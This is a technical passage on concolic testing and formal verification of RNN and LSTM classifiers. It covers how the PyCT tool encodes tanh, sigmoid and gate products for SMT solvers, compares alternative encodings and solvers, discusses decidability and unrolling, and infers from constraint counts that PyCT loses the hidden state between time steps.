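$$W_{xh} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.02 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = (0.2,\ 0.1).$$

The first input is $X_1 = (0.2, 0.4)$. The second is $X_2 = (x, -0.4)$, where $x$ is the free value and starts at −0.8. (The walk-through does not state the −0.4, but it follows from the printed expressions.)

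The first step involves no unknown and yields the plain numbers 0.34 and 0.304, which the walk-through passes on without applying tanh. In the second step, the pre-activation $u$ of the first unit is

$$u = 0.34 \times 1 + 0.304 \times 2 + 0.1x - 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.028 + 0.1x,$$

and the pre-activation $v$ of the second is

$$v = 0.34 \times 0.1 + 0.304 \times 0.2 + 0.02x - 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.02x - 0.0052.$$

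With $x = -0.8$, the numbers stored next to these expressions are 0.948 and −0.0212.

PyCT now runs tanh on $u$. In the walk-through, the three inserted tests come before the tests inside the exponential function. The printed algorithm for tanh calls the exponential function first, which would change the order of the queue. The value 0.948 fails the first five tests and passes the sixth, an assertion in which $e^u$ is already the constant 2.5805. Each test adds one formula to the queue, and each formula also contains the outcomes of the tests before it. The table lists the values of $x$ that satisfy each complete formula and the label the example network gives them.

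| Place in queue | Condition to reach | Values of $x$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u = 0$ | −10.28 | 0 |
| 2 | $u \ge 3$ | 19.72 or more | 0 |
| 3 | $u \le -3$ | −40.28 or less | 1 |
| 4 | $u < 0$ | between −40.28 and −10.28 | 1 below −12.915, otherwise 0 |
| 5 | $u > 1$ | between −0.28 and 19.72 | 0 |
| 6 | assertion on $e^u$ fails | between −10.28 and about −2.38 | 0 |

The example applies softmax directly to the two hidden values, so the network predicts class 0 when $\tanh(u) > \tanh(v)$. Because tanh always increases, this is equivalent to $u > v$, or $1.028 + 0.1x > 0.02x - 0.0052$, which holds when $x > -12.915$.

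The same tests on the second unit add more formulas, each of which includes the six outcomes for the first unit. Those outcomes confine $x$ to the interval from about −2.38 to −0.28. The first formula for the second unit requires $v = 0$, so $x = 0.26$, which lies outside the interval. The next two, $v \ge 3$ and $v \le -3$, require values of $x$ around 150 and −150, so the solver will find all three formulas unsatisfiable. Later conditions in a run are restricted by the earlier ones, even when they concern a different unit.

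The first run ends with hidden values of about 0.739 and −0.021 and probabilities of 0.681 and 0.319, so the label is 0. PyCT then takes the formula at the front of the queue, $1.028 + 0.1x = 0$, and the solver returns $x = -10.28$.

On the rerun, the pre-activations are 0 and −0.2108. The probabilities change to 0.552 and 0.448, and the label stays at 0. The walk-through lists the first hidden value as 2.22, which tanh cannot produce. The correct value is probably $2.22 \times 10^{-16}$, a rounding error, since the printed probabilities match a hidden value of 0.

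The walk-through stops after this second run, but the search can be continued from the formulas in its queue. Every formula from the second run contains $u = 0$, which allows no value of $x$ except −10.28, so none of them can lead to a new input. The next formula from the first run gives an $x$ of at least 19.72, and the label is still 0. The one after that gives an $x$ of −40.28 or less, and the label changes to 1 on the fourth run. A solver given the condition $u < v$ directly would have found a label change in one query. PyCT reaches it through a threshold at −3 that the programmer put into tanh, and only because $x$ is unbounded in the example.

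The missing tanh after the first step changes these figures slightly. With the tanh applied, as in a real RNN and the published loop code, the first step would pass on 0.327 and 0.295. The expressions would then be $0.997 + 0.1x$ and $0.02x - 0.0083$, the first formula would give $x \approx -9.97$, and the label would change below −12.57 instead of −12.915.

### Checking the rewritten network against the original

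Comparing labels can miss an error like the missing tanh in the worked example. For the starting input, the version without the first tanh gives class 0 a probability of 0.681, and the correct RNN gives it 0.679. The labels differ only when $x$ is between −12.915 and −12.57. A tester who compared the predicted classes on a few hundred inputs would probably conclude that the two programs agree.

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) uses symbolic execution to turn a ReLU network into a decision structure with an affine function at each leaf. Subtracting one network's structure from another's gives an exact check of whether the two networks compute the same function, or whether their outputs ever differ by more than a chosen $\varepsilon$ and, if so, on which inputs. In the worst case, the computation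 required grows exponentially with the size of the networks. The method requires the network to be piecewise affine, so it does not extend to tanh RNNs or LSTMs.

The tester of a recurrent network has to rely on measurement instead. A useful first step is to count the transferred weights. The digit RNN should have 28 × 32 input weights, 32 × 32 recurrent weights, 32 biases and 330 output-layer parameters, for a total of 2,282. The count will not reveal misplaced weights, because transposing $W_{hh}$, for example, leaves its size unchanged. Keras stores the LSTM weights in the order input gate, forget gate, candidate, output gate, so code that expects the forget gate first will run without an error but compute a different function.

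The main check is to run both versions on the same inputs, with ordinary numbers in place of tracked values, and to compare the full hidden state at every time step as well as the final scores. Three choices make this comparison more likely to reveal an error:

- The test sequences need at least two steps. The hidden state before the first step is normally zero, so a mistake in $W_{hh}$ has no effect until the second step. In the example, the recurrent contribution to the first unit would then be 0.357 instead of 0.917.
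- The tolerance should be close to the rounding error. Keras normally uses 32-bit numbers and Python 64-bit numbers, so small differences are unavoidable, but a difference in the third decimal place usually points to a mistake in the code.
- The inputs should reach every inserted branch. A typing error in the case for pre-activations of 3 or more shows up only when some unit gets there.

The earliest step with a large difference also helps to locate the fault. A difference at step 1 suggests an error in the input weights, the biases or the activation function, while one that first appears at step 2 suggests an error in the recurrent weights.

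These runs test only the numerical half of each pair. To test the expressions, the tester can run the program on tracked values, substitute a different number for $x$ in the stored expression and compare the result with a fresh run on that number. The expression $1.028 + 0.1x$ passes because at $x = -10.28$ it gives 0, as the program does up to rounding. The output of tanh fails because PyCT has replaced it with the constant 0.739, while the program returns 0 for the new input. The original input would not have exposed this error, since the constant is correct there. Repeating the comparison layer by layer shows where the stored expressions stop depending on $x$.

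Hong and colleagues did not measure this separately for their transformer. They rerun each candidate on the original model, which removes false reports but cannot recover failures that the solver misses because of a faulty translation.

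## Encoding sigmoid, tanh and the products of gates

In a rewritten recurrent network, the first pre-activation that depends on a free input value is a linear expression, which an SMT solver handles well. Applying sigmoid or tanh to that expression makes the problem harder. The tester has to choose how to encode these functions for the solver and, for an LSTM, the multiplications by gates.

### The exponential and the product

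Linear arithmetic covers sums and multiplication by constants. Suppose that a free value $x$ gives one LSTM unit an input-gate pre-activation of $0.4x$ and a candidate pre-activation of $x - 0.5$. The unit then adds the following amount to its cell state:

$$\sigma(0.4x)\,\tanh(x-0.5) \;=\; \frac{e^{0.4x}}{1+e^{0.4x}} \cdot \frac{e^{2x-1}-1}{e^{2x-1}+1}.$$

The product alone would be manageable in principle, because algorithms exist that decide any formula made of polynomials over the real numbers, although their running time grows very quickly with the number of variables. The exponential in sigmoid and tanh is harder to handle. $e^x$ is irrational for every rational $x$ except 0 (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018, *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*), so a solver that stores numbers as fractions cannot write down the exact value of a gate.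 Checking a proposed solution can also fail, because a computer can approximate such functions to any precision, but a formula may hold only at the exact value (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026, *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*).

The divisions, at least, are easy to remove. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, replace $y = \sigma(u)$ by

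$$(e^u + 1)\,y = e^u,$$

and treat tanh in the same way. Since $\tanh(u) = 2\sigma(2u) - 1$, a tester needs to encode only one of the two functions.

### Artificial branches in PyCT

PyCT sends none of these equations to the solver. Its sigmoid function, with variable names changed slightly, is

```
def sigmoid(u):
    if u == 0:
        return 1.0 / (1.0 + exp(-u))
    elif u >= T:
        return 1.0 / (1.0 + exp(-u))
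    elif u <= -T:
        return 1.0 / (1.0 + exp(-u))
    else:
        return 1.0 / (1.0 + exp(-u))
```

The tests only give the concolic search conditions to negate, as in the tanh function of Yu and colleagues, and deleting them would not change any output. Each tanh unit with a symbolic pre-activation gives the search three targets: an output of exactly 0, one close to 1 (0.9951 at the threshold of 3) and one close to −1.

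Reaching one of these targets does not necessarily change the label. For example, a unit can go from 0.7 to 0.9951 without changing which class has the highest score. The label can also change while every unit stays between its thresholds. The perturbation budget can be too small to reach the thresholds, as in the two-step example, so a tester could first record the pre-activations on some ordinary inputs and place the thresholds within the observed range.

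### The exponential function and concretisation

Both activation functions call an exponential function that Yu and colleagues wrote themselves:

```
def exp(x):
    if x < 0:
        return 1 / exp(-x)
    elif x > 1:
        return exp(x / 2) * exp(x / 2)
    else:
        assert 1 + x < math.exp(x) < 1 + 2*x
        return math.exp(x)
```

The first branch handles negative arguments through $e^x = 1/e^{-x}$. The second uses $e^x = (e^{x/2})^2$ to halve an argument until it is at most 1, so 5 becomes 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.625. For this argument, the function tests whether $x$, $x/2$, $x/4$ and $x/8$ exceed 1, which gives the search further thresholds at 1, 2, 4 and 8. The code calls `exp(x / 2)` twice at each halving, so an argument of 5 leads to 15 calls. The second call in each pair repeats the tests of the first, and negating a repeated test contradicts the conditions already on the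 path. Storing `exp(x / 2)` in a variable and squaring it would reduce the 15 calls to four.

Only the third branch describes the shape of the exponential. For $x$ between 0 and 1, every term of the series $e^x = 1 + x + x^2/2! + x^3/3! + \dots$ is positive, so $e^x$ is greater than $1 + x$. Yu and colleagues prove that the terms after $x$ add up to less than $x$, which gives the upper bound $1 + 2x$. The table lists checks of the assertion at several points.

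| $x$ | $1+x$ | $e^x$ | $1+2x$ | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fails |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.649 | 2 | holds |
| 1 | 2 | 2.718 | 3 | holds |
| 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.669 | 3.6 | fails |

The failure at 1.3 is harmless because the function halves such arguments first, but the failure at 0 is a bug. The third branch also receives $x = 0$, which the proof does not cover because it assumes $0 < x < 1$. All three expressions equal 1 there, so the strict inequalities are false and Python stops the program with an error. The search is likely to reach this case because the first target of every activation function is a pre-activation of exactly 0. In their worked example, Yu and colleagues write the same condition with ≤ and ≥, which is true at 0.

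Their lemma also provides tighter bounds that the code does not use. With one more term of the series it gives

$$1 + x + \tfrac{x^2}{2} \;<\; e^x \;<\; 1 + x + x^2,$$

which at $x = 0.5$ narrows the range from between 1.5 and 2 to between 1.625 and 1.75. The price is a quadratic condition in place of a linear one.

The last line returns a plain number without an expression, and Yu and colleagues added the assertion to obtain one more condition first. How that condition works is easy to misread. The inequality is true for every $x$ between 0 and 1, so a solver that understood the exponential could never make it fail. In the stored condition, however, $e^x$ is already a constant. With a current value of 0.5 the condition reads

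$$1 + x < 1.649 < 1 + 2x,$$

which is true only for $x$ between about 0.324 and 0.649. Its negation asks the solver for a value in the rest of the interval from 0 to 1, for example 0.2.

The solver therefore finds a new input, but the program does not follow the predicted path when rerun on it. The function computes $e^{0.2} = 1.221$, which lies between 1.2 and 1.4, so the assertion holds again. Every solution of this formula diverges in the same way, except values at or extremely close to 0. The assertion is a way to move a pre-activation some distance from its current value.

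In an LSTM, concretisation turns all three gates and the candidate into plain numbers, so the cell update never multiplies two unknowns. The cell state is therefore also a plain number, and applying tanh to it adds no conditions. In the 16-unit LSTM for digits, a free pixel reaches 64 of the 80 activation functions at its own time step and none at later steps. The final comparison of class scores is also between plain numbers, so the solver gets no condition for a label flip.

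In return, every formula stays linear in the free values, so PyCT can use a solver for linear arithmetic. Hong and colleagues made the same trade-off in their transformer. Their encoding does not support exponentiation, so they concretise the arguments of the exponentials in softmax and describe the result as an approximation.

### Piecewise-linear functions and tables

The artificial branches would be more useful if each returned a different linear function. For instance, a tester can connect the points on the tanh curve at −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 with straight lines, and use constants outside that range. The approximation returns $0.762u$ between 0 and 1, and $0.762 + 0.117(u - 1)$ between 1 and 3. Its largest error is about 0.09.

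The two-step example of Yu and colleagues shows the benefit. Its pre-activations are $u = 1.028 + 0.1x$ and $v = 0.02x - 0.0052$, and the label changes when $\tanh(v)$ exceeds $\tanh(u)$. On the starting path, $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and $v$ between −1 and 0. The encoding approximates the outputs as $0.762u$ and $0.762v$, so the tester can add the label flip to the formula as $0.762v > 0.762u$. This condition requires $x < -12.915$, but the path requires $x \ge -10.28$, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable". On the neighbouring path, where $u$ lies between −1 and 0, the same condition has solutions such as $x = -15$, and the original network also assigns class 1 to that input. PyCT needed four runs and a threshold at −3 to find a flip.

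A finer approximation needs more pieces. A straight line joining two points on tanh whose inputs differ by $w$ has an error of at most about $0.096w^2$ between them. By this bound, keeping the error below 0.001 between −3 and 3 takes 59 pieces of equal width. With 32 units, there are $59^{32}$ combinations for a solver that has to choose the pieces, although most of the combinations are contradictory. A concolic run avoids this choice because the concrete pre-activations determine one piece per unit, much as they determine the on-off pattern of a ReLU network.

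Results from verification suggest that letting the solver choose the pieces of a piecewise-linear sigmoid becomes slow in deep networks. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of computing the possible outputs of sigmoid networks. One used a piecewise-linear sigmoid in a mixed-integer linear program, where whole-number variables select the pieces. The other used the differential equation $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, which lets a tool for continuous dynamics handle each sigmoid without piecewise approximation. At similar precision, the piecewise-linear method was faster on small networks and on those with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while the other method's grew linearly. An unrolled recurrent network has at least one such layer per time step, so the exponential growth is a serious concern for long sequences.

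Piecewise-linear gates also leave nonlinear products in the formula. If a gate equals $0.6 + 0.02x$ and a cell value equals $1 + 0.3x$, their product contains $x^2$. A lookup table removes this term by dividing the pre-activations into narrow intervals and assigning a constant output to each, so a gate multiplies the cell state by a known number as long as its pre-activation stays in the same interval. However, keeping the error below 0.001 for tanh between −3 and 3 takes about 3,000 intervals, compared with 59 linear pieces. The formula also omits small changes in the gate within an interval, even though they might flip the label.

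Both encodings describe a network slightly different from the original, so a solution may not flip the original network's label, and an "unsatisfiable" result applies only to the approximation.

### Linear relaxations and bounds on products

A linear relaxation keeps the original function inside the formula's solutions. The tester first works out an interval $[l, u]$ for a pre-activation $v$ from the perturbation budget. Two straight lines then enclose the curve on that interval:

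$$\alpha_L v + \beta_L \;\le\; \tanh(v) \;\le\; \alpha_U v + \beta_U.$$

The solver may choose any output between the bounding lines. If it finds no solution, the real-valued network has none either. A solution may use outputs that tanh would not produce, so the tester has to check it by running the network on the solution's input.

The method is more useful when the lines are closer together. In the two-step example, limiting $x$ to $[0, 1]$ keeps the first pre-activation in $[1.028, 1.128]$, where two parallel lines less than 0.001 apart can enclose tanh. On $[-1, 1]$ the lines $0.816v \pm 0.055$ are 0.11 apart, and on $[-3, 3]$ the lines $0.439v \pm 0.323$ are 0.65 apart, about a third of the range of tanh.

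Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, identify intervals that cross zero as the main source of loose bounds in recurrent networks, and they split these intervals to tighten the bounds. This is right for ReLU, because its only corner is at zero. For tanh, the interval's width and the function's curvature also matter. On $[0, 2]$, which does not cross zero, the closest parallel lines that enclose tanh are 0.28 apart, more than twice the distance on $[-1, 1]$. Lin and Hong note that smooth activations behave differently from ReLU here.

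More than one choice of lines is possible. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) derives a formula for the intercept of a tangent to the sigmoid, given the tangent's slope, so an optimiser can adjust the slope of each line to suit the query. For example, the sigmoid has a slope of 0.2 at two points. At the upper one, its value is 0.724 and the tangent is $0.531 + 0.2v$, which lies above the curve for all pre-activations $v$ greater than about −2.1.

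Gate products need bounds of their own. Suppose that a forget gate $f$ lies in $[0.6, 0.7]$ and the old cell value $C$ in $[-1, 2]$. With either factor fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its smallest and largest values must occur at corners of this rectangle. The four corner products are −0.6, −0.7, 1.2 and 1.4, and therefore

$$-0.7 \;\le\; fC \;\le\; 1.4.$$

If the input gate lies in $[0.4, 0.5]$ and the candidate in $[-0.2, 0.6]$, the same calculation puts their product between −0.1 and 0.3. Adding the two intervals gives a new cell value between −0.8 and 1.7. This sum treats the two products as independent, but all the gates depend on the same input, so the true range may be narrower.

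The corner bounds ignore where in the rectangle the factors lie. For $f = 0.65$ and $C = 0.5$ the product is 0.325, but the bounds allow anything from −0.7 to 1.4. Four linear inequalities, the McCormick inequalities, do much better. One of them starts from the fact that $f - 0.6$ and $C + 1$ are both nonnegative. Multiplying out $(f - 0.6)(C + 1) \ge 0$ gives a lower bound on the product, and the other three pairs of distances to the edges work in the same way:

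$$
\begin{aligned}
fC &\ge 0.6C - f + 0.6, & fC &\ge 0.7C + 2f - 1.4, \\
fC &\le 0.7C - f + 0.7, & fC &\le 0.6C + 2f - 1.2.
\end{aligned}
$$

At the same point, the constraints confine the product to between 0.25 and 0.4. In general, each bound differs from the true product by at most a quarter of the product of the two widths, here $0.1 \times 3 / 4 = 0.075$. The solver can replace $fC$ with a new variable $p$ subject to these constraints and stay within linear arithmetic.

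Fixing one factor at its value from the concrete run takes less computation. With $f$ fixed at 0.65, the product becomes $0.65C$, which differs from the true value by at most 0.1 in this rectangle. The cell value stays symbolic, but the formula no longer includes the input's effect on the gate, so an "unsatisfiable" answer no longer provides any guarantee.

### Solvers for nonlinear formulas

Some solvers accept the exponential and the products directly if the tester allows a small numerical error. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) laid the basis for this approach. The tester chooses a tolerance $\delta > 0$, and the procedure loosens each comparison by that amount. An equation $\tau = 0$ becomes $-\delta \le \tau \le \delta$, and $\tau < 0$ becomes $\tau < \delta$. The procedure determines either that the original formula is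 unsatisfiable or that the loosened one is satisfiable.

The requirement that $\sigma(x) = 0.5$ and $x > 0$ has no solution, because the sigmoid equals 0.5 only at 0. With $\delta = 0.01$, a solver may still return $x = 0.02$, since $\sigma(0.02)$ is about 0.505, which is within $\delta$ of 0.5. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", however, the original requirement has no solution.

The theory requires bounds on the variables, and the perturbation budget bounds the inputs. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver that implements the method and produces logical proofs of its answers. When used to search for a label flip, dReal may return an input on which the original class still leads by a small margin. If the formula has a separate equation for each activation, each equation has its own slack, and the combined error in the class scores can be much larger than $\delta$.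 This matters less in testing than in verification, because running the network once on the input shows whether the label has changed.

Cimatti and colleagues take a different route with incremental linearisation, which they added to the solver MathSAT. It begins with almost no information about the exponential and supplies more only where a proposed solution is wrong:

1. Replace each $e^x$ by $F(x)$, where $F$ is a function about which the solver knows only a few simple facts. Replace each product of unknowns in the same way.
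2. Solve the resulting formula with linear arithmetic. If it is unsatisfiable, so is the original.
3. Otherwise, compare the proposed values with the true function, using polynomials that enclose it. Suppose the solver has chosen $x = 1$ and $F(1) = 2$. The true value is about 2.718, so the proposal is wrong.
4. Add a linear fact that excludes it. The exponential curves upwards and the proposed point lies below it, so a tangent will do: $F(x) \ge 2.718x$. For a point above the curve, such as $F(1) = 4$, the solver adds chords, for example $F(x) \le 1 + 1.719x$ between 0 and 1.
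5. Repeat until the formula is unsatisfiable, a solution passes a separate check, or the time or memory limit ends the search.

The separate check has to avoid irrational numbers, so the solver encloses each exponential in an interval with rational endpoints and shows that the formula holds for every value in that interval. A tester can instead run the network on the proposed input, since a flipped label confirms the failure whatever value the solver used for the exponential. In experiments by Cimatti and colleagues, their solver decided more benchmark formulas than dReal and two other solvers.

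Gallego-Hernández and colleagues combined these ideas in the solver Yices2 in 2026. Their method also replaces the exponential at first, but it passes products to an existing procedure for polynomials, so it needs no approximation for gates. The solver assigns values to variables one at a time and checks each complete constraint against the true exponential up to a tolerance. The user can accept a solution that holds within the tolerance or have the solver keep reducing the tolerance until it reaches a definite answer. Across 2,512 formulas, the prototype outperformed MathSAT, cvc5 and dReal on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases.

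These comparisons provide little evidence about recurrent networks, because Cimatti and colleagues took their benchmarks mainly from the verification of dynamical systems and from mathematics. An unrolled LSTM has far more variables than a typical mathematical inequality, and each activation depends on those before it.

### Decidability

These solvers cannot always give an answer, and nobody knows whether any algorithm could for sigmoid and tanh networks. Such an algorithm does exist for ReLU networks, because their verification is NP-complete, though it may take a very long time to run.

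In the 1950s, Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential. Isac and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists if and only if there is one for verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common activation defined as $\ln(\max(0, x) + 1)$. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), Tarski's problem is still open.

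One direction of the proof is short. A tester with an algorithm for Tarski's problem could write every sigmoid and tanh using exponentials, as in the equation for $y = \sigma(u)$ above, and run the algorithm on the resulting formula. Tarski's problem also allows multiplication, so the same argument covers the gate products in an LSTM unrolled for a fixed number of steps.

The other direction has to recover the exponential from a network verifier. Isac and colleagues first construct the logarithm. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

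$$\ln x = \sigma^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \ln(1 + x),$$

and NLReLU supplies the last term. At $x = 0.5$ the terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the verifier can now express multiplication. From there the proof constructs $\exp(1/(1+x^2))$, which is enough by an earlier theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie. This direction depends on NLReLU, and removing it was future work for Isac and colleagues. For an ordinary tanh network, the theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that verification is decidable even if Tarski's problem is not.

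Macintyre and Wilkie showed that Tarski's problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. Ivanov and colleagues proved decidability without the conjecture for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under two assumptions they call mild: the inputs have interval bounds, and certain exponentials, including $e^b$ for every bias $b$ in that layer, are rational. A typical trained network meets the second condition only after someone changes its biases slightly, because stored biases are rational numbers and $e^b$ is irrational for every rational $b$ except 0.

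Allowing an error makes the problem decidable. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that computing a network's output range up to a tolerance is NP-complete for a class of activations that includes sigmoid and ReLU. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that a robust form of verification is NP-complete for tanh and sigmoid. It also cites hardness results by Wurm for several activations that can be used to define the exponential on an interval, such as the Gaussian and arctan. Exact verification with these activations is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

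Because the problem is open, no available solver can guarantee an answer to every exact query about a tanh network, and testers will get "unknown" for some queries.

### Choosing an encoding

The choice of encoding depends mainly on what the tester will do after an "unsatisfiable" answer. If the tester will only move on to the next formula, an approximation is enough. Piecewise-linear activations are a better default in that case than PyCT's plain numbers, because they keep the label flip in the formula. The tester can hold one factor of each gate product constant. PyCT's functions remain the simplest choice for a tester who wants varied inputs and has only a linear solver. In both cases, the tester has to confirm every candidate by running it on the original network.

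To conclude that no failing input exists within the budget, the tester needs every part of the encoding to include the network's true behaviour. Freezing even one gate can invalidate the conclusion. Linear relaxations with McCormick inequalities are a good first choice because a small budget keeps the intervals narrow and the bounding lines close together. If the relaxed formula has a solution that does not cause a failure when run on the network, the tester can try dReal or incremental linearisation on the same query.

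Counting the terms that depend on free values helps show whether a nonlinear solver is practical. In the digit LSTM, a free pixel in the last row of the image leaves 80 activations and 32 products of two unknowns for the solver to handle, but one in the first row leaves almost all of the 2,240 activations. A relaxation or a shorter sequence is more realistic in that case.

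## Carrying the hidden state through the time steps

An encoding of sigmoid or tanh covers one unit at one time step. A recurrent network evaluates these functions again at every step and feeds the results into the next, so the tester also has to decide how the formula carries the hidden state along the sequence.

### Unrolling and the size of the formula

Unrolling replaces the recurrent network with one copy of its cell for each time step. All copies have the same weights, and copy $t$ receives the input $x_t$ and the previous copy's hidden state $h_{t-1}$. The unrolled network has no loop, so a solver can treat it as a deep feedforward network.

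The number of activation functions is a measure of this network's size. For each unit at each time step, a simple RNN evaluates one tanh, while an LSTM layer evaluates three sigmoids and two tanhs and performs three gate multiplications. The table applies these counts to the recurrent layers that Yu and colleagues tested. The share-price network reads 20 days of Microsoft prices and chooses between buying, selling and doing nothing.

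| Network | Units | Steps | Activations | Gate products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit RNN | 32 | 28 | 896 | 0 |
| Digit LSTM | 16 | 28 | 2,240 | 1,344 |
| Share-price LSTM | 8 | 20 | 800 | 480 |
| Film-review LSTM | 100 | 500 | 250,000 | 150,000 |

The formula only needs to include the time steps from the first free input onwards, because all earlier values are fixed numbers. In the digit RNN, if the first free pixel is in row 14, the formula covers 15 steps and 480 activations.

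How the tester writes the formula matters as much as the number of activations. If the tester substitutes each hidden value into the next step, a pixel in the first row of the digit RNN could appear up to $32^{27}$ times, or about $4 \times 10^{40}$, in the expression for a single unit at the last step. The remedy is to give every hidden value a name. In the two-step example, with the free value $x$ in the first step, the tester writes

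$$a = \tanh(0.1x + 0.32), \qquad b = \tanh(0.02x + 0.3), \qquad u = a + 2b,$$

and later equations refer to $a$ and $b$ without repeating their definitions. The digit RNN then needs 896 such equations, each with 28 input terms, 32 recurrent terms and a bias. That makes about 55,000 terms in total, and each further time step adds the same amount. Naming keeps the formula short enough to write down, but the solver still has to reason through 28 layers of tanh.

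### Exact unrolling of ReLU networks

For recurrent networks with ReLU units, unrolling gives a solver an exact description of the network. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) used unrolling to verify controllers with a memory. They knew of no earlier formal method for systems built on recurrent networks. Their controller repeatedly observes an environment and acts on it. A typical property to verify is that a cart on a track will be within 10 units of the start after five time steps.

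The verifiers of the time accepted only feedforward networks, which receive the whole input at the first layer. An unrolled RNN uses $x_5$ only at its fifth layer, so the earlier layers must pass it along. Akintunde and colleagues give two constructions. "Input on Start" multiplies every input by the input weights in the first layer and carries the products forward. "Input on Demand" carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one at its own step. The second carries fewer numbers when the input vector is shorter than the hidden state. For a network with the dimensions of the film-review model, the layers would carry about 4 million values forward with Input on Demand and 12.5 million with Input on Start.

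The units that carry these values must not apply ReLU to them. For example, with the inputs 1 and −0.5, the one-unit network $h_t = \max(0,\, 2x_t + h_{t-1})$ has a first hidden value of 2 and a second of $\max(0, -1 + 2) = 1$. If a ReLU unit carries the second input, or its product with the weight 2, the negative value becomes 0 and the network returns 2 instead of 1.

When the inputs are carried unchanged, both constructions produce the same output as the original RNN on every sequence of the chosen length $n$. The unrolled network then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, in which a binary variable for each ReLU indicates whether it is on. If the environment is linear too, the procedure either proves a property for the given number of steps or finds a violation.

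This exactness depends on ReLU, since no finite set of linear constraints reproduces tanh or sigmoid. Depth is a problem even for ReLU networks. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues worked with RNNs that imitate a decision experiment lasting 110 time steps. They could compute the first ten steps in advance because the inputs were constant, but a hundred layers remained. They explain that exact methods struggle with the number of neurons at such depths, while approximate methods accumulate error at each layer until their bounds are too loose to prove anything.

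According to Zhang and colleagues, solver-based verifiers such as Reluplex and Marabou could handle about a thousand neurons. A ReLU version of the digit RNN would have 896 neurons, just within that limit. A simple ReLU network with 100 units and 500 steps would have 50,000.

### How PyCT loses the state

PyCT avoids these large formulas because its exponential function returns a plain number, so each symbolic expression ends at the activation function. At the next step, `h_prev[j] * W_hh[j][i]` multiplies two plain numbers, and the only symbolic terms in the new pre-activation come from free values in that step's input.

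The path condition therefore splits into separate groups, one for each time step with a free value. If a tester frees one pixel in row 5 and another in row 12, no condition contains both pixels, and none describes how row 5 affects row 12 or the label.

Python concolic testers have long had this kind of problem. The original PyCT was partly a response to an older tool, PyExZ3, which discarded symbolic information whenever a program passed a tracked value to a built-in type constructor such as `int`. PyCT's developers supported more operations and converted constants back into tracked values where they could, which together raised code coverage in their evaluation from 71.55% to 85.68%. Neither change helps with `math.exp`, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues still described the same loss of symbolic information at calls to external functions.

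PyCT can nevertheless find label flips, because the rerun on each solution carries the changed input through all the remaining steps.

### Evidence from the constraint counts

The loss of state follows from the printed algorithms and can be checked against the published constraint counts. Yu and colleagues report the average number of constraints PyCT generated per run in their successful attacks. Only branch tests on symbolic values add constraints, so the count indicates how many activation functions received a symbolic value.

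| Free pixels | RNN, 32 units | LSTM, 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 284 | 402 |
| 4 | 606 | 522 |
| 8 | 885 | 1,276 |
| 16 | 1,893 | 2,167 |
| 32 | 3,297 | 5,081 |

The one-pixel figures are the easiest to interpret. PyCT succeeded on only one image per network at that setting, and in both cases the first satisfiable formula changed the label, so each figure probably comes from a single run.

The printed functions test a nonzero pre-activation at least six times, three times in the activation function and three in the exponential function. The LSTM's 402 conditions therefore account for at most 67 activations. A free pixel reaches 64 activations in the LSTM at its own time step if the state is lost. If the state stayed symbolic, the pixel would reach all 80 at that step and another 80 at the next. The RNN's 284 conditions account for at most 47 activations, which is more than the 32 reached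 in one step but fewer than the 64 reached in two.

A symbolic hidden state could produce a condition count as low as the RNN's only if the free pixel were in the last row, where it would affect no later time step. The pixel is unlikely to be there, because the bottom row of these digit images is normally blank and the testers chose the pixel for its influence on the prediction. For the LSTM, even a pixel in the last row would produce too many conditions, since 80 activations require at least 480.

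The counts for 32 pixels fit the same explanation. They are 11.6 times the one-pixel count for the RNN and 12.6 times for the LSTM, as expected if the 32 pixels lie in about 12 of the 28 rows and each of those rows adds its own group of conditions. If the hidden state were symbolic, every row after the first free pixel would add conditions, even if it had no free pixels. The LSTM's 5,081 conditions would then cover at most ten full time steps, so all 32 pixels would have to lie near the bottom of the image.

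The multiples are rough because the averages for 32 pixels cover many images, while those for one pixel cover only one image. The settings in between are harder to compare because some of those searches took several runs, and later runs probably add fewer new conditions, which lowers the average. The loss of hidden state is still inferred from printed code and averages. A tester running PyCT can confirm or rule out this loss by freeing one pixel in an early row and listing the time steps at which the tool records conditions.

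### Divergence in the two-step network

A lost state can also make the solver's predictions wrong. Take the two-step network with tanh at both steps, and let $x$ again be the first value of the first step, starting at 0.2. The hidden state after the first step is then (0.327, 0.295), and the first unit's pre-activation at the second step is

$$0.327 + 2 \times 0.295 = 0.917.$$

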